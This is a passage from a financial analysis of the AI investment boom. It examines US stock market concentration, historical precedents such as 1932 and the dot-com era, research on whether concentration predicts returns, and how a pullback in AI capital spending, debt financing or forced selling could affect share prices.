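In February, Slok raised the possibility of a "J-curve", in which a company's profits can dip before they rise because it must first pay for software, training and reorganisation to adopt a new technology (Fortune, 2026). In July, he said he expects large companies outside technology to be slow because of regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing processes (Fortune, 2026). He worries that share prices already assume a faster payoff. A J-curve would explain the weak results so far, but early results would look the same if AI had little to offer these companies.

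Competition could also permanently keep AI from raising these companies' profits. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $100 million, 300 workers who cost $100,000 each, and a profit of $10 million. AI lets it manage with 30 fewer workers, saving $3 million a year. Its competitors do the same, and they all cut their prices until the saving is gone. The company now has revenue of $97 million and still earns $10 million, so the benefit has gone to its customers rather than its shareholders.

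Revenue per worker would still rise 8%, from about $333,000 to $359,000, so Slok's data on revenue per worker is more useful here than his data on profit margins. If companies across the S&P 493 were saving a lot on staff and passing the savings on to customers, their revenue per worker should be growing. Slok finds that it is flat after inflation.

He also sees no effect in the San Francisco Fed's estimate of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from adding workers or equipment. The measure is noisy, so an effect as small as current AI spending implies would be easy to miss.

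This may be changing, judging by early signs in employment. Goldman found that, outside manufacturing, American industries where more firms use AI now tend to have slower employment growth and higher unemployment. The correlation doesn't prove that AI is replacing workers, but it is what we would expect if companies were starting to save on staff. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits across the economy, partly by disrupting the labour market. Slok argues that in business "intelligence is mostly judgment", so he doubts that cheaper models will be enough.

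## Is this much concentration unusual, and does it predict poor returns?

The American stock market is about as concentrated as it has ever been. There is little evidence that the whole index does badly after such periods, but better evidence that the largest companies later lag the rest. Most of the research covers the ten largest companies, whatever their business, because earlier periods had no comparable group of AI companies.

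### The ten largest companies

Cembalest wrote in June that the ten largest companies made up 17% of the S&P 500's market value in 2015, about the same as in the mid-1990s. By June 2026 the ten largest made up about 40%. Their share of the profits analysts expect over the next 12 months has also risen.

A group's share of the index's expected profits can differ from its share of market value. It equals the group's share of market value times the index's price-earnings ratio (price divided by profit per share), divided by the group's own ratio. If the index traded at 22 times expected profits and the top ten companies at 28 times, a top ten with 40% of the index's value would have about 31% of its expected profits.

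Longer records cover the whole American stock market, so their percentages are lower than those for the S&P 500, which makes up only about 80% of that market. In *Stock Market Concentration* (2024), a study for Morgan Stanley Investment Management, Mauboussin and Callahan found a peak of 30% in 1963 and a low of 12% in 1993, and cited an estimate of 38% for 1900. Morningstar's *Stock Market Concentration Has Surpassed Its 1930s Peak* (2026) uses 100 years of data from the Center for Research in Security Prices and puts the previous record at 37.3%, in May 1932. PWL Capital's *The US Stock Market is Concentrated. So What?* (2026) gives the most recent whole-market figure, based on an index fund's holdings.

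| Date | Top ten's share | Market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 38% | all US shares | Mauboussin and Callahan |
| May 1932 | 37.3% | all US shares | Morningstar |
| 1963 | 30% | all US shares | Mauboussin and Callahan |
| 1993 | 12% | all US shares | Mauboussin and Callahan |
| 2015 | 17% | S&P 500 | Cembalest |
| End of 2023 | 27% | all US shares | Mauboussin and Callahan |
| October 2025 | 37.7% | all US shares | Morningstar |
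| June 2026 | 34% | all US shares | PWL Capital |
| June 2026 | about 40% | S&P 500 | Cembalest |

Morningstar's headline claim that concentration has passed its 1930s peak rests on a margin of 0.4 percentage points. Mauboussin and Callahan put concentration at 33.8% in September 2025, nearly four points below Morningstar's figure for a month later. That gap is about ten times the margin of the record, so the data support only the claim that concentration is close to its highest in a century.

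The 1932 peak came when share prices were close to their lowest, nearly three years after the 1929 crash. Concentration can rise in a crash if the biggest companies fall less than the others. *Concentrating on Concentration* (Haghani and White, 2026) cites the columnist Jason Zweig's point that the telephone company AT&T alone was 12.7% of the market in June 1932, and that people who bought shares then earned extraordinary returns. That isn't much comfort today, because shares are no longer cheap.

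The largest companies of 1932 were also in very different businesses. The top seven were AT&T, Standard Oil, General Motors, the chemicals maker DuPont, the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and two gas utilities. A failure in one of these industries would have done little harm to most of the others. Today's largest companies mostly sell AI, buy the equipment for it or make that equipment, so nearly all of them could suffer if AI disappoints. Historical comparisons of the top ten's weight don't measure this shared dependence, which is arguably the most unusual thing about the present market.

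### Is the United States less concentrated than other countries?

Cembalest presents the 40% as less alarming than it looks, because only Japan and India have lower figures in his chart of about 50 countries. Mauboussin and Callahan ranked the United States fourth lowest of 12 large markets at the end of 2023. By September 2025 it had moved to fifth lowest, behind India, Japan, China and Canada, according to the Reuters columnist Jamie McGeever.

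The ranking is correct, but many of the other countries have small markets, where high concentration is almost unavoidable. If all companies were the same size, the top ten would make up 20% of the value of a market with 50 companies, but only 0.3% with 3,500. One successful exporter can also make up much of its home country's stock market. TSMC is over 40% of Taiwan's, and the phone maker Nokia was about two thirds of Finland's in the early 2000s.

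A better comparison is the companies' share of a world portfolio. American shares were about 60% of the value of all the world's shares in 2023. If they still are, ten companies with 34% of the American market make up about 20% of the world's. If ten Swiss companies made up 70% of a market that is about 2% of the world's value, they would be 1.4% of a world portfolio, and a Swiss investor could avoid most of the risk by buying foreign shares. An investor who already owns a world portfolio cannot reduce the risk from Nvidia or Microsoft that way. Mauboussin and Callahan found that the ten largest companies' share of a global index had more than doubled in the ten years to 2023, to 19%, and that nine of the ten were American.

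Bye, Kvaerner and Werker, whose 2026 working paper Haghani and White summarise, allow for market size by measuring the fraction of a country's companies needed to make up a third of its market value. They still find the United States no more concentrated than other developed countries. They also show that luck alone can produce a top-heavy market. In their model, all companies start identical and have the same expected growth, but random shocks make each one's value fluctuate by 27.5% a year. After 50 years, about 1% of the companies account for a third of the value.

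The American market is more concentrated than that. According to PWL Capital, ten of its nearly 3,500 securities, or about 0.3%, account for a third of its value. The model would take about 70 years to reach that level, so chance remains a possible explanation, though a less convincing one.

### The effective number of companies

The top ten's share has an obvious weakness as a measure: it would be the same if each of the ten were 4% of the index or if one were 31% and nine were 1%. Economists often use the effective number of companies instead. If *w* is each company's share of the index's value, the effective number is

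1 / (sum of *w*²)

If four companies each make up 25% of an index, their squared weights are 0.0625 each and add up to 0.25, so the effective number is 4. If one company makes up 70% and the other three make up 10% each, the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the effective number is 1.9. The second index is about as diversified as one split equally between two companies.

The same calculation shows how much the S&P 500 has changed. The table assumes that the index has 500 companies and that the 490 outside the top ten all have the same weight.

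| Top ten's weights | Sum of squared weights | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% each (17% in total) | 0.0043 | 233 |
| 4% each (40% in total) | 0.0167 | 60 |
| One at 9%, nine sharing 31% | 0.0195 | 51 |

The last row is close to the real index, because Nvidia alone made up 9% of the index in May, according to Fortune (2026). PWL Capital puts the index's effective number at 45, near the lowest ever, but reports similar lows in 1926, 1957 and 1981.

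However, the formula treats companies as separate bets. If the AI companies' share prices all moved exactly together, they would in effect be a single holding of about half the index, and the effective number could not be much above 4. In reality they move together only partly, so an index fund's true effective number is somewhere between 4 and 45, and it falls when AI news moves the whole group at once.

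### Most shares are well below their highs

Market breadth, the extent to which an index's members share in its gains, was very low by two measures in autumn 2026. Mon Guide Finance, citing J.P. Morgan Asset Management's October analysis, reported that on 25 September nearly 60% of the S&P 500's members were more than 20% below their all-time highs, while the index was within 1% of its own. That was one of the highest proportions in about 435 observations since 1990. Only about 30% of members had beaten the index over the previous three years, one of the lowest shares since 1991.

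An index can reach a record while most of its members are falling because the largest ones make up so much of its value. If 40 companies account for half of an index's value and rise 20% while the rest fall 15%, the index rises 2.5%.

The first measure makes the market look a little worse than it is, because a company that peaked in 2021 or 2000 counts as being below its high. Goldman Sachs used the past year's highs instead, and in May it found the median member 13% below its high, according to Fortune. Breadth also doesn't always track the market's health. The share of members beating the index was highest, at over 70%, in the early 2000s, when the dot-com giants were collapsing and the index was doing badly.

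In the same May note, Goldman warned about momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. Its basket of such shares, which moved almost in step with AI stocks, had gained 25% in three months. After similar surges near market highs in mid-1998, late 1999 and late 2021, the index's returns were weak. This time the index was roughly 4% or 5% higher by early October, so it had not crashed, but the gain is not strong evidence against the warning. Three or so earlier episodes are also too few to establish that such surges predict weak returns.

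### Goldman's forecast of a lost decade

The best-known prediction that concentration would hurt the index came from Goldman Sachs on 18 October 2024. Its strategists, including David Kostin, forecast that the S&P 500 would return 3% a year over the next ten years, including dividends, compared with 13% in the previous decade and a long-term average of 11%. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported that their forecast ranged from −1% to 7%. Bloomberg's *Decade of Big S&P 500 Gains Is Over, Goldman Strategists Say* (2024) reported that they saw a 72% chance that the index would do worse than Treasury bonds and a 33% chance that it would lag inflation.

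Quartz reported that the extreme concentration was the main drag on the forecast. Goldman argued, as quoted by The Daily Upside, that firms find it "extremely difficult" to keep sales growth and profit margins high for long. If growth slows at the largest companies, a concentrated index has few others big enough to make up for it. This is a reason to expect slower profit growth, but that leads to poor returns only if share prices don't already reflect it.

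So far the forecast looks much too low. The index rose from about 5,865 on the day of the note to 7,819 on 6 October 2026, a gain of 33% before dividends, or roughly 16% a year. Goldman's forecast of 3% a year compounds to 34% over ten years, and with dividends the index returned slightly more than that in two. For the forecast to be right, the total return over the remaining eight years would have to be slightly negative. Even for the top of Goldman's range to be right, the index could return only about 4.6% a year from here.

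Both outcomes are possible. The index returned just 3.6% a year from 2000 to 2013, according to Mauboussin and Callahan. But an investor who had acted on the forecast would have missed large gains. Morningstar says the same of anyone who sold in late 2020, when the ten largest companies' share of the index passed its dot-com level. The index has more than doubled since then.

### Testing the link with returns

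Mauboussin and Callahan found that the index has done better than average while concentration was rising and worse while it was falling. The largest contrast is between 1994-99, when the index returned 23.5% a year, and the 14 years that followed. Investors can't trade on this because they only learn afterwards when concentration peaked. When the study came out in June 2024, the top ten's share was already close to its 1963 peak. The share kept rising, and the index had gained nearly 50% by October 2026.

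Kritzman and Turkington (2025), in *The Fallacy of Concentration*, tested a rule that investors could have followed. Each month, the rule compares the effective number with its past values. If the market is more diversified than in 80% of earlier months, the rule puts 80% of the money in shares and the rest in cash, and if it is more diversified than in only 10%, the rule puts 10% in shares. Using data from 1926 onward, they compared the rule with always keeping 67.8% in shares, which was the rule's average.

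| | Constant 67.8% in shares | Fewer shares when concentration is high |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly return above cash | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Volatility | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| Return divided by volatility | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Avoiding concentrated markets therefore lowered returns and increased risk. The peer-reviewed Financial Analysts Journal published *The Fallacy of Concentration* in April 2026. PWL Capital reports tests in six countries, including the United States. The constant mix earned more in four of them and was not more volatile in any. Haghani and White ran a similar test with three other measures of concentration and found almost no difference. The ratio in the table's last row was 0.43 for a constant mix and averaged 0.42 for the rules.

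These results are good evidence against selling shares just because the market is concentrated, but weaker evidence that concentration is harmless. A century of monthly data contains more than a thousand observations but only a handful of separate peaks in concentration, so one bad decade after the current peak could change the averages noticeably.

Kritzman and Turkington's data also don't fully support their claim about risk. They divided the S&P 500 into five groups of equal total value, from the 328 smallest companies to the eight largest, and called the risk of the smallest and largest groups "essentially the same". Monthly volatility was similar in those two groups, at 19.1% and 18.5%, but it was only about 16% in the three groups between them. In the worst tenth of months, the eight largest companies lost at least 6.5%, compared with 5.1% for the smallest, so moving money from medium-sized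 companies to the top eight made a portfolio somewhat riskier. They also acknowledge that concentration in companies isn't the same as concentration in the risks those companies share, and those shared risks are the main worry about AI.

The change in large companies' weight may be more useful for forecasting than its level. *Davids, Goliaths, and Business Cycles* (2017) tested the yearly change in the weight of the 250 largest American companies. Among the traditional predictors, it was the best single predictor of the market's return over the next quarter, but it explained only 6.3% of the variation between 1976 and 2011. The proposed reason is that small companies have more trouble raising money in bad times, so they shrink relative to large ones when investors are most nervous. If so, higher returns should follow a jump in the large companies' weight. But the current rise has come during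 a boom, so this explanation fits it poorly.

### Do the largest companies fall behind?

The evidence that concentration matters is stronger for which stocks do best than for how the whole index does. CFA Institute published an analysis of the 500 largest American companies from 1964 to 2024. When the top ten's share was above 23%, an equal-weighted portfolio of the other 490 came out ahead over the next five years 88% of the time, compared with 39% when the share was below about 19%.

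The 88% overstates how much evidence there is. Five-year periods that start a month apart share 59 of their 60 months, and every period in the data started by the end of 2019. Most of the high-concentration periods must therefore come from the 1960s, the 1970s and the years around 2000. The analysis largely misses the 2020s, when the largest companies kept outperforming.

Academic work points the same way, however. *Why Investors Should Keep An Eye on Small-Cap Stocks* describes research by Emery and Koëter, who suggested that a concentrated market directs too little money to small companies, so those companies' shares are cheap and should earn more later. They tested this on American data from 1926 to 2021, measuring concentration by the sum of squared weights. Quantpedia's *The Distribution of Stock Market Concentration in the U.S. Over the History* gives what appears to be their result,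 that concentration significantly predicts small companies' extra return, even after controlling for the largest firms' share of the economy's sales and how far they can raise prices above costs.

The largest company has been a poor investment for most of the post-war period. Mauboussin and Callahan calculate that from 1950 to 2023, owning whichever company was largest at the start of each year earned 1.9 percentage points a year less than the index. The second largest beat the index by 2.6 points and the third by 1.6. Between 2014 and 2023, however, the largest company beat the index by 15.9 points a year.

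Advisor Perspectives' *Slimming Down a Top-Heavy Market* (January 2025) predicted that smaller companies would probably beat the giants over the next decade. The Magnificent Seven's weak first half of 2026 gives this prediction some support, but the biggest gains went to other AI companies, so the largest companies can lose their lead without the index becoming less dependent on AI.

Many of the people producing this research have a financial interest in the answer. Hartford, whose data platform supplied the CFA Institute analysis, runs active funds, which can beat the index more easily when smaller companies outperform larger ones. Turkington works for State Street, one of the largest managers of index funds, whose customers would rather hear that concentration is harmless. Either side could still be right, but these interests are a reason to give more weight to tests that others can repeat.

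### The comparison with 2000

Valuations were far higher at the dot-com peak. In January Cembalest put large technology companies' price-earnings ratios at roughly half their level at that peak. He also put American technology companies' ratios at one to three times their expected profit growth rate in recent years, compared with four to eight times in the dot-com era. Young, unprofitable companies were also a smaller part of the market than in the dot-com era.

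Mauboussin and Callahan give figures for the three largest American companies at the end of 1999 and the end of 2023.

| End of 1999 | Price / expected profit | Yearly return, 2000-2013 | End of 2023 | Price / expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 65 | −1.0% | Apple | 29 |
| General Electric | 42 | −1.4% | Microsoft | 31 |
| Cisco | 97 | −5.6% | Alphabet | 21 |

Cisco, an internet equipment maker, is often compared with Nvidia. Its shares returned −5.6% a year over 14 years, including dividends, so shareholders lost more than half their money. Some of today's largest companies have become cheaper relative to their earnings since 2023. Aptus Capital Advisors' *The Market in Pictures, June 26* (2026) put the average price-earnings ratio of Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon below 20.

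Today's largest companies also earn more profit relative to their size. Mauboussin and Callahan calculated economic profit, which is what a company earns beyond the return its investors require. A company with $1,000 of capital that earns 13% when investors require 8% has an economic profit of $50. In 2023 the ten largest companies had 27% of the market's value and 69% of its economic profit. The 69% overstates their share, because companies that earn less than investors require count as negative and shrink the total. Even so, it is hard to argue that investors valued the largest companies only on hopes of future profit.

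JPMorgan's case that this isn't another bubble depends heavily on profits. Cembalest had already attributed most of the index's 2025 gain to profit growth, and in October he extended the argument to technology shares around the world, with Japan as the main exception. In the S&P 500's technology sector, growth in expected profits since January 2024 exceeded the whole return, because price-earnings ratios had fallen. The January 2024 starting date helps this argument, because the 42-company basket's price-earnings ratio rose about 15% when measured from November 2022. If analysts' forecasts were too optimistic, this calculation would also count the excess as profit growth rather than as a higher valuation.

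A low price-earnings ratio can be misleading when profits are temporarily high. Suppose a chipmaker's shares cost 25 times its profits and it keeps 41.7% of its revenue as profit, the record margin that Aptus gives for the semiconductor industry. If a shortage is holding up prices and the margin later returns to 30%, today's price is about 35 times the profit it would earn on the same sales. Investors used to allow for this by paying less per dollar of a chipmaker's sales when margins peaked, but over the past year they have paid more. Aptus concludes that either the industry has become less cyclical or investors are exuberant.

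Delayed depreciation and paper gains on AI labs can also make the hyperscalers' ratios look too low. If a quarter of a company's profit came from paper gains, a ratio of 20 would be about 27 without them.

Cembalest notes that technology investment is now larger relative to the economy than in the dot-com years. In 2000 the main danger was that investors were paying too much for each dollar of profit. The danger now is more that profits depend on a spending boom, so a fall in profits could do as much damage as the fall in valuations did then.

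Interest rates also make today's valuations look less modest. The ten-year Treasury yield was about 5.3% in early October, among its highest levels since 2002, according to Mon Guide Finance. A share priced at 20 times profits earns 5% of its price a year, slightly less than the bond pays, so buyers are relying on profits to keep growing. Haghani and White dismiss concentration as a reason to sell and consider valuation the real problem. In February they expected American shares to return only about one percentage point a year more than inflation-protected government bonds over the long term.

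## What would a cut in AI spending do to profits and share prices?

A cut in AI spending would hurt the companies that supply data centres sooner and harder than the hyperscalers that made it. How far the whole index fell would depend largely on the reason for the cut. If Microsoft found a way to serve its customers with fewer chips, its shares might rise while Nvidia's fell. If customers weren't paying enough for AI, both companies' shares would fall, along with the value of their stakes in frontier labs.

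### From a cancelled order to a lower share price

If the four hyperscalers cancelled $100 billion of planned AI spending, Nvidia would lose about $34 billion of sales, based on Cembalest's breakdown of that spending. Nvidia would have kept about $19 billion of that as profit, but its profit would probably fall by more, because it would still have to pay its engineers. Makers of servers, networking equipment and cooling systems would lose smaller amounts.

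The hyperscalers save $100 billion in cash, but their reported profits change much less at first because they would have spread the cost over several years. This delay in recording costs, which raised the index's profits during the boom, now means that the combined profit of buyers and suppliers falls straight away and recovers only later.

Analysts can lower their profit forecasts even if AI spending doesn't fall. The hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion in 2027. If they spent $730 billion again in 2027, their suppliers would sell as much as the year before, but 27% less than that forecast implies. Chipmakers have the most to lose. In June, analysts expected American semiconductor companies' profits to grow 98% in 2026, more than five times as fast as the hyperscalers', according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *The AI investment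 boom is reshaping stock market winners* (2026).

Share prices can fall further than profit forecasts, because investors usually pay less for a dollar of profit once profits stop growing. American chip shares traded at 22 times expected profits in June, only one point more than the S&P 500. If profit forecasts fell 30% and the multiple fell to 18, the shares would lose 43% of their value (0.70 × 18/22 = 0.57). J.P. Morgan Asset Management considers the low multiple a reason to stay positive about chipmakers, but expects that a pullback in AI spending would hurt them more than other technology companies.

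Lower share prices also make raising money more expensive. The hyperscalers don't need to sell new shares, but the labs do, and so do many neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI computing. A lab that can't find investors may be unable to pay for the computing it has ordered, which gives its cloud provider a reason to cut spending again.

The main offset is that the hyperscalers would keep more cash. AI capital spending took 33% of their operating cash flow in 2023 and will take an estimated 93% in 2026. That would leave $7 of every $100 their operations bring in for dividends, share buybacks and everything else. Cutting AI spending by a fifth would raise this to about $26.

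Investors have rewarded this kind of restraint before. In October 2022, Meta's shares fell about 25% in a day after it reported lower profits and forecast higher spending. In February 2023, it cut its capital spending plan by about $4 billion and announced $40 billion of share buybacks, and its shares rose 23% in a day. Better-than-expected sales also helped.

In the earnings season before June 2026, higher spending plans lifted a hyperscaler's shares only when analysts also raised their revenue forecasts. The July sell-off after Alphabet raised its spending forecast fits that pattern. So the 42 companies' shares would not necessarily all fall together if spending slowed.

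### Two rough calculations

The December 2025 estimates put the 42 companies at 53% of the index's market value and 34% of its profits. Multiplying 53% by the percentage fall in the companies' market value, or 34% by the percentage fall in their profits, gives the direct effect on the index. The table repeats each calculation with a newer but less exact figure for the companies' portion of the index.

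| Shock to the AI companies | Their share of the index | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices halve | 53% of market value (December 2025) | −26% |
| Share prices halve | 49% of market value (October 2026, Bianco's 41 companies) | −24% |
| Profits fall 20% | 34% of profits (December 2025) | −7% |
| Profits fall 20% | 42% of profits (mid-2026, including one-time investment gains) | −8% |

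Neither shock is a forecast. The price calculation assumes that the other companies' share prices don't change, which is unlikely. The index would lose about 31% if those prices fell 10% as investors sold shares of all kinds, and about 22% if they rose 10% as investors moved money out of technology.

It also assumes that the shares in the basket move together. Nvidia was 9% of the index in May, so if its shares halved and nothing else moved, the index would lose 4.5%. If the hyperscalers' shares rose at the same time because of their extra cash, the loss would be smaller.

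Share prices would fall by more than the 7% calculated for profits, because investors pay about twice as much for a dollar of the basket's profit as for a dollar of other companies' profit. If the basket's profits fell 20% and investors kept paying the same price for each dollar of profit, its share prices would fall 20% and the index would fall about 11%. If investors also paid 20% less for each dollar of the basket's profit, the basket would fall 36% and the index 19%.

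It also leaves out companies outside the basket that have profited from data-centre construction. If a slowdown in construction cut the combined profits of all the companies outside the basket by 5%, the index's profits would fall by a total of 10%, not 7%.

Paper gains on investments in the labs could disappear even faster than sales. In the second quarter of 2026, one-time investment gains at two companies were about 13% of the index's profits, nearly twice the effect of the 20% shock in the table. But that quarter was exceptional, and most investors probably wouldn't pay 20 or 30 times a gain that may not recur.

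### Where the money comes from

A slowdown could do more damage in 2027 than it would have done in 2024, mainly because companies are increasingly borrowing to build data centres. A company that has borrowed must keep paying interest even if the data centres earn nothing, whereas one using its own cash can stop spending when it likes.

JPMorgan's research arm forecasts $5.5 trillion of AI-related capital spending through 2030 and expects debt to fund $4.1 trillion of it, or about three quarters. Estrada reports that loans cover more than 85% of a project's cost on average, and over 90% in some cases. If a loan covers 85% of a data centre's cost, a 15% fall in the data centre's value wipes out the owner's 15% stake, and the lender bears any further loss.

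Bond sales are on course to exceed JPMorgan's forecast. In June it expected the hyperscalers to sell $150 billion of bonds in the United States in 2026 and the equivalent of $100 billion abroad. By November, the Bank of England estimated that their AI-related bond sales would exceed $305 billion for the year, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bond sales by companies with good credit ratings. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the hyperscalers' share of such bonds at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024. The two shares probably differ because they cover different companies or periods.

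Most of the hyperscalers can easily afford higher borrowing costs. An extra percentage point of interest on $305 billion of bonds would cost about $3 billion a year, and JPMorgan expects the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to pass $900 billion in 2027. Cembalest makes the same case by dividing a company's debt, minus its cash, by a year's profit before interest, tax and depreciation. The median S&P 500 company has a ratio of 2. Meta had more cash than debt at the start of 2025, and its ratio was still only 0.37 after it sold $30 billion of bonds in October. In his June 2026 edition, Cembalest still considered the hyperscalers' debts low compared with other companies', except for Oracle's.

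Oracle is a much weaker borrower. OpenAI has promised to pay it $60 billion a year, money that OpenAI wasn't yet earning when Cembalest described the deal in January. In return, Oracle must provide data centres that it hadn't yet built and that will need 4.5 gigawatts of power, about as much as four nuclear plants produce. Oracle has far less spare cash than the hyperscalers, so it has borrowed heavily. Between September 2025 and the end of the year, before any hyperscaler had cut its spending, Oracle's shares fell about 35% and the extra interest that investors demanded to hold its debt instead of government bonds rose by 0.9 percentage points.

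Meta's Hyperion project shows how a company can take on an obligation like debt without reporting it as debt. Hyperion is a data-centre complex in Louisiana owned by a joint venture, in which Meta holds 20% and the investment firm Blue Owl holds 80%. Blue Owl's part of the venture borrowed $27 billion to build it. Starting in 2029, Meta will rent the complex on renewable four-year leases, so in principle it can leave after four years.

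But leaving could be expensive. Meta has guaranteed the complex's resale value, up to a limit that always exceeds the outstanding debt and falls to zero after 20 years. If Meta leaves and a sale doesn't raise enough to repay the bondholders, Meta has to pay the difference. The credit-rating agency S&P doesn't count the guarantee as Meta's debt, because it expects the complex to keep enough of its value. Cembalest does count the project's debt, which raises Meta's ratio from 0.37 to 0.63. He estimates that Meta is paying about $3.5 billion extra, in today's money, to keep Hyperion's debt off its books.

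Meta would most want to leave the complex during a slump in demand for data centres, when the complex would also be worth least. The guarantee shifts much of that risk from the bondholders back to Meta, but not all of it. The venture can take on more debt that ranks ahead of theirs. If the venture's board decides not to sell the complex, an appraiser sets its value, and too high an estimate would leave the bondholders short.

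The same problem affects deals in which AI companies invest in their own customers. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, by the IMF officials Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), describes a review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors supplied about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. The IMF calls the danger "wrong-way risk", because the investments lose value just when the promised revenue is in doubt. The companies that received the money owe about $320 billion of the debt, and a handful of them account for most of the financing and promised revenue.

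### Rich sponsors and earlier booms

Cembalest and colleagues argue that this boom is less likely to end in defaults, as earlier booms did, because the hyperscalers can use money from their other businesses to cover losses. But they also argue that this wealth makes overbuilding more likely, since the companies could keep building long after the returns have become too low.

Earlier investment booms in airlines, casinos, fibre-optic cable and gas turbines depended more on outside money than the AI boom does. When lenders and shareholders became unwilling to keep funding the telephone and internet companies that were laying cable around 2000, those companies stopped ordering equipment. In early 2001, Cisco's sales fell 30% from one quarter to the next, from $6.75 billion to $4.73 billion. It went from a profit of $0.9 billion to a loss of $2.7 billion, partly because it wrote off about $2.2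 billion of inventory it no longer expected to sell.

A company like Alphabet, which earns tens of billions of dollars a quarter from search, can keep spending on AI even when lenders won't lend. This protects Nvidia from a collapse as sudden as Cisco's, but less than it used to, because AI spending now takes 93% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow. They could maintain the current level for years, but they can't keep increasing it much faster than their cash flow without borrowing more. Their suppliers' profit forecasts depend on further increases.

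Competition could also keep spending too high. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has modelled AI investment as a contest, and Fortune (2026) reports its finding that competitive pressure raises spending while reducing the industry's total gain. A textbook version shows why. Several companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each keeps spending until another dollar would raise its expected winnings by only a dollar. With *n* equal competitors, each spends

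100 × (*n* − 1) / *n*² billion dollars

Two competitors spend $25 billion each, or $50 billion together, and four spend $18.75 billion each, or $75 billion together. The prize is $100 billion in both cases, so the industry's gain shrinks from $50 billion to $25 billion. If the prize turns out to be worth only $60 billion, the four companies lose $15 billion between them, although each made a sensible decision given what it knew.

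Several cloud companies can make money from AI spending at once, whereas the model's contest has only one winner. But the model still explains why executives might keep spending even if they suspected the industry as a whole was overbuilding. The BIS warned that disappointing returns could turn the boom into a "protracted investment bust".

Past booms are less helpful for predicting which companies would survive a cut in AI spending. Cembalest and colleagues found that the early leaders ran into trouble in nearly every case, but some industries then went through long periods of competition, failures and mergers, while others quickly came to depend on a single dominant company. An index fund would eventually own the winner either way, but it would also hold the losing companies as their shares fell.

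### What could set it off?

The most obvious trigger for a cut is AI revenue that arrives late or falls short. The European Central Bank (ECB) writes in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that current valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, and that circular financing makes it hard to judge how much demand is real. In November, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey also named weaker public trust in AI as a risk, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

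Cheaper models could hurt the labs even if demand for AI kept growing. Cembalest reported that by April 2026 the best Chinese open models cost 10 to 50 times less per token than the leading American ones and performed nearly as well. The founder of Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, said it had moved its whole service from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, predicted that within a year 80% of AI workloads would run on models that were 99% cheaper. Cembalest considers the evidence mixed on how many companies are switching. The ECB also says cheaper models are a threat to AI companies' expected earnings, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

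Investors feared a cut in AI spending on 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled American ones. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping nearly $600 billion off its market value. Vistra, Constellation and GE Vernova, which sell power or power equipment, each fell by about a fifth or more. Apple and Meta rose, probably because cheaper models would lower their costs, and the S&P 500 fell only 1.5%. Nvidia's shares recovered within months as the hyperscalers kept raising their spending, so the episode shows how a scare spreads through the basket but not what a lasting cut would do.

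A conflict over Taiwan would be much harder to absorb. Eight of the world's ten largest companies by market value depend heavily on chips from TSMC, and hardware containing those chips brings in more than a third of their combined $2 trillion of revenue. AI spending would fall because companies couldn't get the chips. The hyperscalers' existing chips would become more valuable, but Nvidia and Apple would have little to sell. Cembalest estimates that the United States might make 30%-35% of the advanced chips it needs by the end of the decade, so this risk will last for years.

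Competition from Chinese chipmakers is a slower threat. China supplied 10% of its own AI chips in 2021 and about 40% in 2026, and Morgan Stanley projects about 80% by 2030. Nvidia would lose sales gradually, giving investors time to adjust. Power shortages could also develop slowly. Data centres can't use their chips without electricity, so chip orders would slip, while utilities and the owners of data centres that already had power could charge more.

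Higher interest rates could bring down share prices without any cut in AI spending. A simple formula for a share's value divides next year's cash payment by *r* − *g*, where *r* is the yearly return investors require and *g* is the payment's growth rate. With *r* at 8% and *g* at 4%, the share is worth 25 times the payment. If higher interest rates push *r* up to 9%, the share's value falls 20%, to 20 times the payment, even though the company's prospects haven't changed. The faster a company is expected to grow, the more a change in *r* affects its value.

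This is largely what happened in 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero to more than 4%. Microsoft's shares fell 29%, although its profit fell only about 5%. Amazon and Nvidia lost about half their value, and Meta lost 64% as its advertising business slumped and its spending rose. The S&P 500 fell 19%. An equally weighted version of the index fell less, by about 13%, partly because energy shares rose by more than half. Large falls in the biggest technology companies' shares are therefore a realistic possibility, and other companies' shares can only partly offset the effect on the index.

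Interest rates are a concern again, as government bond yields have risen in many countries. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggests that AI investment may be pushing up rates by increasing demand for capital. Bonds may also protect investors less than they used to when share prices fall. The IMF noted in April that shares and longer-term government bonds in the largest economies had fallen together after war broke out in the Middle East.

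Share prices can also fall sharply without any of these events. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reported that Alphabet's shares fell about 10% around its third-quarter results in late October 2026, although its cloud revenue had doubled and it hadn't cut its spending. The Bank of England described repeated swings since July in what investors expected AI companies to earn, but found that the effects on other markets had been limited.

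### Forced selling

Some investors have to sell when prices fall, whatever they think of the companies. Leveraged funds are the clearest example, because the amount they must trade follows from simple arithmetic.

Suppose a fund with $100 million of its investors' money promises three times the daily return of an index of chip shares. It needs $300 million of exposure, which it gets through borrowing or derivatives. If the index falls 10%, the fund loses $30 million, leaving it with $70 million and $270 million of exposure. Three times $70 million is $210 million, so it has to sell $60 million of exposure, usually near the end of the trading day.

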